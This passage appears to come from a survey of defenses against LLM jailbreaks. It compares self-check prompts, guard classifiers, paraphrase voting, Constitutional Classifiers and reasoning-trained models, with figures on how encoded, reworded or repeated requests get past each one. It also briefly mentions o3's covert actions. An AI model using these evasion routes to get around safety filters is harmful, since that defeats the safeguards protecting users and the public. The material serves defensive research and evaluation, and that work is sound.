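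Qwen's result also limits the theory, because Qwen refuses almost every encoded request under SAGE but blocked the smallest share of its own answers. Refusing a request and condemning an answer it has already written are apparently different skills for a model. The evidence supports a single ranking of models by readiness less well than it supports the weaker claim that a self-check's strength depends on the target.

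### Changing what the instructions ask for

Because many Llama responses contained an analysis but no refusal, Zhang and colleagues tried two versions of a simple fix that required the model to state a verdict. One version kept SAGE's analysis and required an explicit verdict at the end. The other dropped the analysis and asked for only a verdict. Both kept the rule to refuse harmful requests and help with harmless ones. The researchers recorded a prediction that both changes would strengthen SAGE, most of all on the models that often neither refused nor gave harmful help.

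| Model | Published instructions | Analysis, then a required verdict | Verdict only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69 | 83 | 84 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 26 | 28 | 52 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22 | 86 | 67 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 8 | 37 | 64 |

The table shows how many requests were broken within 100 attempts, all from one round with the earlier encoding. All eight changes made SAGE weaker. The increase of 2 on Llama-3.3-70B is small enough to be chance, but the other seven range from 14 to 64. The prediction about where the effect would be largest was also wrong. Asking for only a verdict weakened SAGE most on Gemma, where only 2.5% of responses in the main round had neither refused nor complied.

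The changes also altered how the models ranked by protection. With the required verdict added, Qwen went from one of the better-protected models to the least protected. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a self-check relies on the model reaching a verdict in its own way, and that prescribing the steps interferes with this.

Two rewordings and one type of attack are not much evidence for such a general claim. A simpler possible explanation is that both rewordings ask the model to write something else before it refuses, which may remove the opening refusal that protected Qwen and Gemma so well. In the main round, fewer than 1% of the responses that opened with a refusal went on to give harmful help. Counting how often each model wrote "harmful" and then helped anyway would show whether the verdicts became worse or the models stopped following them.

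This test also changed only the model's instructions. No software read the verdict the model wrote or blocked the answer based on it. The result is a reason not to rely on a model to follow its own verdict, but it doesn't show that enforcing the verdict with software would fail.

SAGE apparently holds up much better when its instructions are reworded than when the steps themselves change. In the rephrasing test by Ding and colleagues, GPT-4o reworded the instructions while keeping their meaning, so the model still had the same two checks to perform and the same way to refuse. The new wording made almost no difference. The later changes, which had a much larger effect, altered the procedure.

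The two tests also differ in how much weakening they could detect. Ding and colleagues made one attempt per disguised request at temperature zero, and attack success stayed between 0% and 4% for every version and model. Suppose a rewording raised the per-attempt success rate from 1% to 3% on every request. A single-attempt test with 100 prompts would record about two more successes, which could easily be chance. With a hundred independent attempts per request, the share of requests that succeed at least once would rise from 63% to 95%. An operator who translates or adapts SAGE's instructions would need to repeat each request many times, at the temperature the product uses, to find out whether the new version is as strong as the old one.

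## Screening by a separate model, and combining defenses

SAGE samples a new verdict on every attempt, so Zhang and colleagues recommend separating screening from answering and using a gate that always gives the same verdict for the same text.

Llama Guard 3 served as such a gate in the round that compared sampling temperatures. An attacker who sent one fixed encoded prompt a hundred times succeeded on 9 of 100 requests on Llama-3.1-8B, 10 on Gemma-2-9B and 9 on Qwen2.5-7B. Each count was lower than the same model's count under SAGE or SelfDefend in that round. Setting the target model's temperature to zero lowered the counts with Llama Guard 3 by only one to three requests.

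The remedy works well against an attacker who repeats one prompt, but less well against one who rewords it. In the experiment that separated the effect of encoding from that of variation, paraphrasing the encoded requests raised the number that succeeded despite the same gate from 13 to 57. Zhang and colleagues measured only the remedy's effect on attacks, not the delay, computation or over-refusal that a separate call may add.

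### Each new wording is another chance to pass

Counting a gate's verdicts doesn't require judging any answers. Zhang and colleagues made 100 attempts at each of 100 requests. They counted a request as "admitted" if at least one attempt got past the gate, and an admitted request as "broken" if it then led to harmful help. They tested Llama Guard 3 as published and WildGuard with an added step that standardizes the text first, with Llama-3.1-8B as the target.

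| Gate | Form of the request | Attempts that passed | Requests admitted | Requests broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | Surface variation | 2.6% | 53 | 16 |
| Llama Guard 3 | Fixed encoding | 13.2% | 14 | 13 |
| Llama Guard 3 | Paraphrases | 30.6% | 86 | 52 |
| WildGuard | Surface variation | 44.7% | 93 | 78 |
| WildGuard | Fixed encoding | 60.0% | 60 | 58 |
| WildGuard | Paraphrases | 10.6% | 67 | 26 |

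A single encoded attempt was five times as likely to pass Llama Guard 3 as a single attempt with surface variation, but over repeated attempts surface variation got almost four times as many requests through. Llama Guard 3 nearly always gave the same verdict when an encoded prompt was repeated. Of the encoded requests, 10 passed on all hundred attempts, 86 never passed, and 4 passed on some attempts. The first attempt therefore tells an attacker with a fixed prompt almost everything about whether it will pass. With surface variation, 53 requests passed at least once, for a total of 258 passes, and most commonly a request that passed did so only once.

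Some requests were still much harder to get through than others. If every variation of every request had the same 2.6% chance of passing, about 93 requests would have gotten through after a hundred attempts each, instead of 53.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that a new wording gives the attacker another chance only if it changes something the particular classifier responds to. They compared surface variation with paraphrasing, each of which produced about a hundred different prompts per request. They had predicted that paraphrasing would do better against both classifiers, but surface variation did better against WildGuard, and paraphrasing did better only against Llama Guard 3. An operator would therefore choose Llama Guard 3 after testing both classifiers with surface variation alone, but WildGuard after testing them only with paraphrases.

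### Passing the gate and getting an answer

A gate on requests reads the prompt before the target model runs, so the number of requests it admits should not depend on the target. With each of three target models, WildGuard admitted 93 requests with surface variation and 60 with the encoding. Llama Guard 3 admitted 53 with surface variation each time, and 14 or 16 with the encoding. An operator can therefore measure a gate's admissions once and reuse the result when the target model changes.

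Once a request is admitted, its success depends on both the target model and the attack. Across both gates and all three models, 88% to 100% of the admitted encoded requests succeeded, compared with 21% to 84% of those admitted through surface variation. The range for surface variation is wide partly because the gates passed different numbers of attempts. WildGuard passed almost half of them, so the target usually received many versions of an admitted request, while Llama Guard 3 often passed just one. The rate also varied by target model. Of the 93 requests that WildGuard admitted through surface variation, 84% succeeded on Llama but only 37% on Gemma.

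Admission counts therefore overstate the harm from surface variation much more than the harm from encoding. Llama Guard 3 admitted 53 requests with surface variation and 14 with encoding, but only 16 and 13 of these were broken on Llama-3.1-8B, which is too close to say which attack was stronger.

A deterministic gate gives a fixed prompt the same verdict every time, but the target samples a new answer on each attempt, so repeating a prompt that has passed also helps an attacker a little. With WildGuard in place, the encoded attack kept 53% of its undefended success rate on one attempt and 61% of its undefended coverage after a hundred. For surface variation, the figure rose from 56% to 88%. Zhang and colleagues had expected no rise for the fixed prompt.

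### Stopping 99.8% of attempts and losing 12 requests

On Gemma, SAGE stopped 99.8% of encoded attempts and Llama Guard 3 stopped 95.6%, so about nineteen times as many attempts succeeded against Llama Guard 3. But after a hundred attempts per request, 12 requests had succeeded at least once against SAGE and 10 against Llama Guard 3. That difference is too small to rank the two defenses, especially since SAGE's count on Gemma had changed by seven between two earlier runs.

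Roughly 440 attempts succeeded against the gate, but they involved only 10 requests, or about 44 successes per request. The 23 successful attempts against SAGE were spread over 12 requests. Most of the gate's extra failures were repeated successes on requests that had already succeeded at least once.

An attempt counts as "stopped" here if it produced no harmful answer. The gate blocked 92.5% of attempts, and about 3% more passed the gate but got no harmful answer from Gemma. SAGE has no separate blocking step, so the attempts it stopped were all ones where Gemma's own response was not harmful.

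### Standardizing the text first

If a gate is vulnerable to new wordings, an obvious fix is to undo the differences before it reads the prompt. Zhang and colleagues tried a common form of text normalization that replaces unusual characters with standard equivalents, puts everything in lower case and collapses repeated spaces. They measured its effect as

collapse rate = 1 − (different prompts after) / (different prompts before)

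Each request's 100 prompts were all different before normalization and stayed different after it, so the collapse rate was zero. Converting to lower case removes the random capitals but leaves the letters out of order and some characters wrong. A spelling corrector might merge more of these prompts, though it wouldn't merge paraphrases.

Without a gate behind it, normalization slightly helped the attacker. On Llama-3.1-8B, the success rate of single attempts with surface variation rose from 11.3% to 15.0%, probably because the target received cleaner text. Coverage after a hundred attempts stayed at 89%. An operator who plans to rely on normalization should count how many prompts remain distinct after it, which takes a few lines of code and no model calls.

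### Paraphrasing and voting

With SemanticSmooth, the defender paraphrases each request in several ways and takes a vote on the answers. On Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, this cut the per-attempt success rate of encoded requests by about a third, but it reduced coverage by only two and four percentage points, respectively. Even on Gemma, where the per-attempt rate fell from 52% to less than 3%, more than half of the requests still succeeded at least once.

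Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, analyzed when voting can work. Let α be the probability that the target refuses one altered copy of a harmful prompt, and let N be the number of copies. The vote refuses the prompt with probability at least 1 − ε if

α ≥ 1/2 + √( ln(1/ε) / (2N) )

For 95% reliability, ε is 0.05, and the condition requires α to be at least 0.62 with 100 copies or 0.89 with 10. With five copies, it requires α to be more than 1, so the theorem guarantees nothing. A direct calculation for five copies shows that voting strengthens whatever the target already tends to do. If the target refuses 80% of altered copies, the vote refuses 94% of the time. If it refuses 40%, the vote refuses 32% of the time, which is worse than no vote.

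The theorem also covers only a single attempt. To keep the chance of any failure in a hundred independent attempts below 1%, an operator needs an ε of 0.0001. With α at 0.8, the condition then requires 52 copies, and the target must answer each one in full.

Lin and colleagues propose raising α by changing each copy twice. Their method first disrupts random characters or words, which can damage a tuned attack. It then repairs the text, for example by paraphrasing it or correcting the spelling, so that the target receives normal language. This may well work better than disruption alone. But α also depends on the prompt, which the attacker chooses, and an attacker with many attempts can search for prompts that the model rarely refuses even after repair.

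### Judging a prompt many times

A defense can apply voting to a judge model's verdicts instead, which takes less compute because the judge doesn't have to answer the request. *Defense Against the Dark Prompts* (Armstrong, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes one such defense, called DATDP. An evaluating model reads the prompt, reasons step by step about whether it is dangerous or looks like a jailbreak attempt, and ends with "yes" or "no". The software repeats this 5 times with Claude 3.5 Sonnet or 25 times with Llama-3-8B, whose verdicts vary more. Each "yes" adds 2 points and each "no" subtracts 1, and the software blocks the prompt if the total is positive.

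With these weights, a prompt is blocked when more than a third of the verdicts are "yes", which means at least 9 out of 25. If the evaluator says "yes" 80% of the time, the prompt has less than a one-in-a-million chance of passing. At 50% it passes about 5% of the time, and at 20% it passes about 95% of the time. Repeated judging, which Zhang and colleagues recommend, therefore makes a variable verdict nearly constant, but that verdict is consistently wrong when the evaluator usually misses the harm.

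Armstrong and colleagues tested DATDP on prompts with surface variation:

| Prompts | Number | Blocked with Claude | Blocked with Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks published with *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* | 1,045 | 100% | 100% |
| New attacks that succeeded against Llama-3-8B | 1,000 | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| New attacks that failed against Llama-3-8B | 1,000 | 99.5% | 100% |
| Plain harmful requests | 159 | 100% | 98.7% |
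| Ordinary harmless prompts | 250 | 0% | 0.4% |

The second row is good evidence for the idea behind self-checks, because Llama-3-8B blocked nearly all of the prompts that had worked against it. Despite its small size, it was also almost as good an evaluator as Claude. About 12 verdicts per prompt, half the number used, seemed to be enough for Llama.

Armstrong and colleagues expect DATDP to make this attack about 500 times harder without changing how success grows with the number of attempts. The factor of 500 corresponds to a gate that misses 0.2% of successful prompts at random. In their replication, 26,946 of 795,000 prompts had succeeded, so such a gate would still pass about 54 of them. But the prompts DATDP missed don't look random. Most asked for slanted or offensive writing, where the line between harmful and harmless is harder to draw, and several were versions of the same request.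 The attack may become much less than 500 times harder for requests like these, and more than 500 times harder for blatantly dangerous ones.

The DATDP paper does not test the defense on encoded requests. The evaluator looks for signs of a jailbreak as well as for harm, so it might flag an odd programming task even without identifying the underlying request. That would be useful, but it could also block legitimate code, and 250 ordinary prompts are not a demanding test of over-refusal. SelfDefend's result is a reason for caution, since an attacker still succeeded with about 20 of 100 encoded requests despite its separate judge.

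A version of DATDP that judged responses instead of prompts blocked only 760 of 1,000 responses to successful attacks. But it blocked the responses to all three prompts that the prompt check had missed, which suggests using both checks.

### Stacking defenses with different weaknesses

Zhang and colleagues propose putting a gate in front of SAGE because the two fail against different attacks. Nobody has tested the combination. On Llama-3.1-8B, Llama Guard 3 let through 14 requests with the fixed encoding. If SAGE failed on 67% of those, as it did on the whole list, about 9 would succeed. Requests that are both paraphrased and encoded are harder to stop, and they succeeded for more than half of the list against either defense alone. How many would get past both depends on whether the wordings that pass the gate are also the ones that SAGE handles badly.

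Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, tested many other combinations. They started from 19 attacks and 15 defenses, chose five attacks to represent the rest, and gave each a fixed budget of 5 to 80 attempts per request. They measured coverage within that budget, so repetition is part of the test. They recommend three stacks for different priorities:

| Stack | Reduction in attack success | Loss of usefulness | Extra delay | Over-refusal on two newer models |
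|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two gates on requests, Self-Reminder, three gates on answers | 97.4% | 9.2% | 2.16 s | 7.6% and 8.0% |
| Two gates on requests, two gates on answers | 94.6% | 7.8% | 0.48 s | 8.0% and 7.2% |
| Two small gates on requests | 86.7% | 9.6% | None | 1.2% and 1.2% |

Usefulness is how often a judge preferred the system's answers to a reference model's. The over-refusal figures come from XSTest. Without the added defenses, neither newer model (GPT-5.4-mini or Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite) rejected any of XSTest's harmless prompts. On these two models, the stacks reduced attack success by 85% to 100%.

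Most of the reduction in attack success comes from the gates. Self-Reminder alone reduced attack success by 18%, while WildGuard, used as a gate on requests, reduced it by 80%. But combining gates helps less than their separate results suggest. WildGuard alone left about 20% of the original attack success, and Prompt Guard alone left 46%. If their misses were unrelated, the two together would leave roughly 9%, but they left 13%. Classifiers trained on similar data probably miss some of the same prompts.

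Settings also matter, since Prompt Guard rejected every request in the comparison by Mia and colleagues but reduced usefulness by less than 1% here. The five attacks don't include the encoding that defeated SAGE. Luo and Han included that encoding among the original 19 but chose another disguise that worked better on undefended models, so an operator can't assume that the stacks stop the encoding as well as they stop the five.

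*DoubtProbe* deals with that kind of encoding directly. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DoubtProbe*, start from the observation that a disguised request has to keep its harmful content somewhere, though not in a form that is easy to summarize. Their first check uses this in three steps:

1. A model breaks the request down into a structured list of its contents.
2. A second call rebuilds the request from that list alone, without access to the original.
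3. A third call compares the two versions and blocks the request if something important was lost or distorted.

The comparison can detect a disguised request even when the first two steps miss its harmful purpose, because the rebuilt request then tends to leave out the hidden part. A second, simpler check has a model classify the original request directly as safe or unsafe. Either check can block the request, and both run in parallel with the target model, as SelfDefend's check does.

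The results with Qwen2.5-72B show why Yin and colleagues use two checks. The first three columns are attack success rates.

| Version | Requests presented as code | Role-play prompts | Prompts refined by another model | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 15.2% | 42.8% | 45.1% | 0.1% |
| Reconstruction only | 0.4% | 42.3% | 34.2% | 1.6% |
| Direct check only | 8.7% | 32.6% | 4.9% | 1.3% |
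| Both | 0.1% | 24.9% | 4.9% | 1.9% |

Reconstruction works very well against code but barely works against role-play, which is coherent text and loses little when a model rebuilds it. The direct check has the opposite strengths. On the prompts closest to Zhang and colleagues' encoding, attack success fell from 96.9% to 0.2% (one prompt in 520), while SelfDefend's intent version left it at 59.8%. DoubtProbe increased response time by 5% in a small test.

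Those figures come from fixed prompts, so they are weak evidence of how the defense would handle a hundred attempts at each request. Yin and colleagues also ran three automated attacks that revised their prompts in response to the defense, and these succeeded on 4%, 10% and 22% of 100 harmful requests. None of the three specializes in encodings. The comparison with other gates also needs caution, because Llama Guard 3 refused 81% of harmless requests in this set-up, whereas Luo and Han measured only small losses of usefulness with a Llama Guard model. Still, DoubtProbe is the most promising of these published designs against encoded requests, and running it through the hundred-attempt test would be straightforward.

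### Filters weaker than the model they guard

Filters are usually smaller than the models they protect, since an operator has to run them on every request. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove that this leaves a weakness that training is not guaranteed to fix. Roughly, for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there can be a model and a way of producing harmful prompts such that no filter much faster than the model can tell the two kinds of prompt apart.

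The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are cryptographic puzzles that hide a message quickly but take a set amount of computation to open. The harmful instruction is locked inside a prompt that looks like any other. The model has enough computing time to open the puzzle and follow the instruction, but the filter doesn't, and without opening it the filter can't detect that the prompt contains an instruction. A related theorem covers filters that check the model's answers in settings where judging harm is difficult, and it holds even if the filter runs longer than the model.

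Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the model in their proof may be contrived, but they argue that weaknesses in cryptography have often looked artificial until someone exploited them. They also doubt that a stronger filter would solve the problem, because a filter as capable as the model would itself need to be made safe.

The theorem rules out a general guarantee, but it doesn't show that ordinary gates fail. It concerns harmful prompts that are indistinguishable from innocent ones, whereas a request disguised as a programming task usually looks strange. Llama Guard 3 blocked 87% of encoded attempts, and a gate can block a suspicious prompt without decoding it if the operator accepts more over-refusal. Still, encodings create the same imbalance whenever the target can read something that the gate can't. The theorem covers filters that work from outside the model, not those that use the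 target's internal computations.

### Classifiers in deployment

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are filters of that kind, trained on synthetic examples generated from written rules about what is allowed. The version described here covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first version cut jailbreak success from 86% to 4.4%, but it required 23.7% more computation and raised the refusal rate for harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points.

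That version checked requests and answers separately. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports two ways around it. Attackers scattered the pieces of a request through a longer harmless text for the model to reassemble, or had the model write its answer in coded language that looked innocent without the question. Both methods also make the model's answers less useful to the attacker. On a test of graduate-level science, two such attacks lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy from 74% to 32% and 49%.

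The team then built three successors and paid outside testers to try to make them answer eight target questions. The team counted a jailbreak as serious if it got answers to more than five of the eight, with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Computing cost relative to the first row | Serious jailbreaks found | Attempts | Refusals in real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
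| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads the answer together with the request | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| A small classifier, then a larger one for flagged cases | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| A probe, then a probe and classifier for flagged cases | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

A probe is a simple formula that computes a harm score from the hidden states the target model already produces as it writes. The team estimates that, for a typical open model, a probe takes about 20,000 times less computation per token than even a small separate model. In the final system, the probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and blocking depends on a weighted average of the two scores. The probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes, so they work better together than two classifiers do. Anthropic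 puts the total extra computation at about 1%.

The refusal rate of 0.05% comes from a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, during which the system ran in the background. The rate is low partly because few people ask about these weapons, so a gate that covered every kind of harm in HarmBench would probably refuse more. The improvement is large compared with the 0.38% reported for the first version, but modest compared with the 0.073% in the table. The two intermediate systems refused slightly less than the final one.

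The evidence on security is encouraging but weaker than the number of attempts suggests. At the rate of the first system in the table, 198,000 attempts would produce an average of 3.7 serious jailbreaks, with about a 12% chance of one or none. At the third system's rate, that chance would be nearly 50%. Cunningham and colleagues also report that experts outside the paid program used automated tools and considerable effort to find universal jailbreaks, which work across a whole range of questions, for the third system. Testers found no universal jailbreaks for the final system in more than 1,700 hours.

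These attackers could learn from their failures, which makes the test more realistic than plain repetition. But the test only counts strategies that work on most of the questions, so an attacker who got one harmful answer after a thousand tries would not appear in the table. The results can't be compared with SAGE's coverage. When a classifier reads answers as well as requests, repeating the same request can get a different result, because the target model samples a new answer each time.

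### Accounts that keep retrying

Every defense in this section gets weaker as attempts accumulate, so an operator might do better to limit attempts. Luo and Han mention that providers may apply stronger filters to accounts flagged for repeated violations, citing Anthropic's user-safety page as an example. They describe this as a problem for researchers, because later tests may face a stricter system than earlier ones. None of the studies here measured how much such a policy lowers coverage.

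A gate makes the policy easier to carry out, because software can count the blocks on each account without recognizing different versions of one request. In the Gemma test, an attacker who made a hundred attempts at a typical request would have been blocked about 92 times. At Anthropic's refusal rate, an ordinary user would be blocked about once in 2,000 requests. A limit of ten blocks would easily separate attackers from ordinary users, except perhaps those in fields where false alarms are common. Anthropic's probe, for instance, flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

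Such a limit would work best against attacks that need many tries. With surface variation behind Llama Guard 3, only 0.23% of attempts on Llama-3.1-8B succeeded, so ten attempts per request would succeed on at most about 2 requests in 100, compared with 16 after a hundred attempts. The limit would not stop the ten encoded requests that passed Llama Guard 3 every time, because they never trigger a block. Attackers can also open new accounts, and anyone who runs an open model privately has no account to lose. With SAGE alone, an operator would need a way to recognize refusals in the model's text before counting them.

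## Models trained to reason about a request before answering

SAGE depends on how well a model follows instructions to look for harm. Developers can instead train a model to consider whether a request is acceptable before it answers. Training could make the model's verdict more accurate and its answer more likely to match that verdict. It is less clear whether training helps with SAGE's other weakness, that the model samples a new verdict on every attempt.

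### Learning written rules

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes the method that the company used for o1 and its other early reasoning models. It has four steps:

1. OpenAI trains a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. The model receives requests together with the safety rules that apply to them, and writes out its reasoning and an answer. A reward model, which scores responses and has access to the rules, filters out poor examples.
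3. OpenAI removes the rules from the prompts and fine-tunes the model on these examples. The reasoning still refers to the rules, so the model has to learn what they contain.
4. In a final round of reinforcement learning, the model answers more requests, and the same reward model scores its responses.

Earlier training methods used written rules only to decide which responses to reward, so the model had to infer the rules from examples. SAGE prompts a model to look for harm but relies on the model's existing idea of harm.

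OpenAI illustrates the method with an example in which a user sent o1 a request in a simple letter-substitution cipher and told it not to print the decoded text. In its reasoning, o1 decoded the request, wrote that the user seemed to be tricking it, compared the request with the rules and refused. This fits the argument for self-checks, but it is one response that OpenAI chose to publish.

OpenAI also reported that o1 was better than GPT-4o and other leading models of the time at resisting jailbreaks while refusing few harmless requests. The blogger thezvi pointed out in *On Deliberative Alignment* that those jailbreaks had been designed for models that don't reason this way, and expected attackers to develop new ones that target the reasoning.

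### Drafting an answer and checking it

The answer to a disguised request often reveals the purpose that the request hides. *Reasoned Safety Alignment* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses this in a method called ReSA. The model first writes a one-to-five-sentence summary of the answer it would give, then checks the summary against safety policies, and then answers or refuses. Software shows the user only the final answer or refusal. LLM Self Defense also judges the answer instead of the request, but it needs a second model call.

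The training set has 80,426 examples. About 35,000 are harmful requests, most of them disguised, and about 45,000 are harmless, including 29,072 that look like jailbreaks. A model without safety training wrote the answers to the harmful requests, and other models wrote the summaries and safety checks. Cao and colleagues removed examples in which the check's conclusion contradicted its reasoning, since these could have taught the model to ignore its own analysis.

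One version, ReSA-SFT, learns only from these examples. Another, ReSA-RL, uses reinforcement learning. For a harmful request, its reward is

0.45 · (draft is safe) + 0.45 · (final answer is safe) + 0.1 · (format is correct)

where each term in brackets is 1 or 0. A model that drafts a harmful answer, catches it and refuses therefore earns 0.55, while a model whose draft is already harmless can earn 1. Rewarding safe drafts makes it less risky to show users the reasoning. It also means that the draft no longer has to reveal what the model would have answered, so more of the protection probably comes from the draft and less from the check.

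The next table compares both versions with the original models and with a Llama Guard filter on the answers. HarmBench's classifier labeled the responses to StrongREJECT's requests, and the harm figures are the percentages it labeled harmful. The average covers plain requests and seven sets of attacks, of which ReNeLLM is the closest to an encoding.

| Model | Defense | Harmful, average | Harmful, ReNeLLM | Harmless XSTest prompts refused | Harmless jailbreak-like prompts refused |
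|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 34.7% | 24.0% | 6.4% | 0.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama Guard | 12.9% | 2.9% | 6.4% | 1.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ReSA-SFT | 4.2% | 1.9% | 2.8% | 0.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ReSA-RL | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.8% | 4.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 47.1% | 73.8% | 5.6% | 0.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Llama Guard | 13.1% | 4.2% | 5.6% | 1.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | ReSA-SFT | 4.5% | 3.2% | 3.6% | 1.6% |
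| Qwen2.5-7B | ReSA-RL | 0.7% | 3.2% | 0.4% | 11.2% |

Both versions did better on average than the gate. Reinforcement learning improved resistance to ReNeLLM less than it improved the average. On Qwen, it made no difference against ReNeLLM according to this classifier, and Llama Guard classified 8.3% of ReSA-RL's responses to that attack as harmful. This was ReSA-RL's worst result for any attack, even though its training had rewarded responses that Llama Guard classified as safe.

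Cao and colleagues report less over-refusal, which holds on XSTest. But the Qwen model trained with ReSA-RL refused 11.2% of harmless prompts that resemble jailbreaks, compared with 0.8% for the original model. It may have learned to treat any elaborate prompt as suspicious. That would help against disguised attacks but annoy people who write long role-play prompts for innocent reasons.

ReSA also makes models somewhat less capable and slower. Qwen's average score on mathematics, coding and general knowledge fell from 78.0% to 75.5% with ReSA-SFT, and a set of mathematics problems took 77 seconds instead of 58. A variant that learns to skip the check on ordinary questions took 62 seconds.

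The method needs little data. In a smaller test on Qwen, 49% of the original model's responses were safe, compared with 89% after training on 500 examples and 94% after training on the full set. The training probably draws on knowledge of harm that the model already had, since 500 examples are unlikely to add much. This fits the premise that models can identify more harmful requests than they refuse.

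ReSA-SFT responded safely 93.3% of the time on two sets of attacks that weren't tuned to the model being tested, compared with 90.0% for the researchers' version of deliberative alignment and 80.2% for OpenAI's o4-mini. These figures don't fairly rank the two methods, because the researchers' version of deliberative alignment may differ from OpenAI's and ReSA's training examples included both types of attack.

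### The verdict is still sampled

Training doesn't remove the randomness in the verdict. Under ReSA, one model samples the draft, the check and the answer in a single generation, and the probability of a complete response is

p(draft | request) · p(check | request, draft) · p(answer | request, draft, check)

A model trained with deliberative alignment also samples its reasoning and then its answer, so a new attempt can lead to different reasoning and a different verdict. Training changes how likely each outcome is, but may not eliminate the unwanted ones. When OpenAI later used deliberative alignment to discourage covert actions by its models, o3's rate of such actions fell from 13% to 0.4%.

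How much protection a low failure rate gives depends, as before, on whether successful attacks cluster on a few requests. If ReSA-RL on Llama fails in 0.4% of attempts, a hundred independent attempts per request could succeed on anywhere from 0.4% to 33% of requests. For ReSA-SFT, which fails in 4.2% of attempts, the upper end is almost 99%. The main ReSA experiments don't show where the true figures lie in these ranges. Four of the attacks go beyond single attempts by revising their prompts in response to the target, but the experiments don't measure how the share of requests that succeed grows with the number of attempts.

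An operator could fairly easily prevent the model from answering after its own check finds harm. ReSA marks where the check ends so that software can hide it. The same software could read the verdict and block any answer that follows a finding of harm, although the model would still sample the verdict itself.

*Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) tests a training method that doesn't rely on reasoning, using surface variation with up to 7,200 attempts per request. The training reduced coverage from 98% to 14% on Llama 2 7B and from 82% to 12% on Gemma 2 2B, so training can keep coverage fairly low over thousands of attempts. This result may not carry over to encoded requests, because SAGE also did well against surface variation but much worse against encoding.

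Ordinary safety training can leave a model much more exposed. Nguyen and colleagues sampled 100 responses to each of 50 harmful requests at temperature 0.8, without any attack prompt. By their manual count, about 42% of the requests drew a harmful answer at least once. They conclude that safety training may make harmful answers less likely without ruling them out. Nothing in the design of ReSA or deliberative alignment rules them out either, although their rates may be much lower.

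### Does more reasoning help?

In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tested whether more reasoning protects a model better. They varied how long o1-preview and o1-mini reasoned.

The clearest gains came on tasks with unambiguous rules. In one, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked passage in which an attacker tried to make it give a wrong answer. For a fixed amount of attacker effort, the attack's success rate usually fell toward zero as the model reasoned longer. It sometimes rose at first, probably because the model needed some reasoning to carry out the attacker's more complicated instructions. Longer reasoning also helped against instructions hidden in web pages.

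On harmful requests, longer reasoning improved resistance to a fixed set of 35 known jailbreaks, even when the score counted only the worst tenth of responses to each request. But an automated attacker that had up to 25 attempts and learned from its failures succeeded within a few attempts, however long the model reasoned.

Zaremba and colleagues attribute much of this to the scoring. The attacker often removed the harmful purpose and asked for general information on the same subject. OpenAI's policies may allow such an answer, but the judge counted it as a success for the attacker because it was relevant to the original request. This explanation is reasonable, but it also points to a limit of reasoning, since a model that reasons carefully about its rules will still answer a request that the rules permit, even if the answer helps someone with a harmful aim.

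Forty human testers also attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning without knowing which level they faced. They continued until they had 20 successful prompts per level and then tried each prompt at the other levels.

| Measure | Level 1 (least reasoning) | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 (most reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per success | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
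| Prompts from other levels that also worked | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

Testers needed roughly twice as many attempts to succeed at the highest level of reasoning (23) as at the lowest (11). The small differences among the middle levels may be chance, since there were only 20 successes per level. For a persistent attacker, 23 attempts are not much more of an obstacle than 11. If every attempt had the same chance of success, the rates would be about 9% at the lowest level and 4% at the highest, and a hundred attempts would almost always be enough at either. This is only a rough guide, because human testers learn as they go.

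An attacker may also be able to shorten the reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues found a prompt that did this, and it worked much better on o1-mini than on o1-preview. They note that an operator could watch for unusually short reasoning.

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found that smaller open models, including versions of DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3, can also benefit from more reasoning if the attacker can't see it. When the attacker could see the reasoning, more of it consistently made the models less robust. A longer chain of reasoning has more places where harmful content can appear. This matters for ReSA-SFT in particular because its draft may contain the answer that the model then refuses to give, and anyone who runs an open model can read the draft.

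Reasoning may also help least against unfamiliar attacks. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes that extra reasoning gives more protection when the parts of an attack resemble the model's training data, and that already robust models therefore gain the most. If that is right, longer reasoning should help more against encodings that safety training covered than against new ones.

### Frontier models in 2026

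*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested three Anthropic models on 7,826 harmful requests. An attack counted as a success only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, rated the response harmful. The tests didn't include the filters and monitoring that a product may add.

| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
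|---|---|---|---|
| Six fixed disguises, one attempt each | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not tested |
| One persuasive rewording | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Search that adapts to the model's responses | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |

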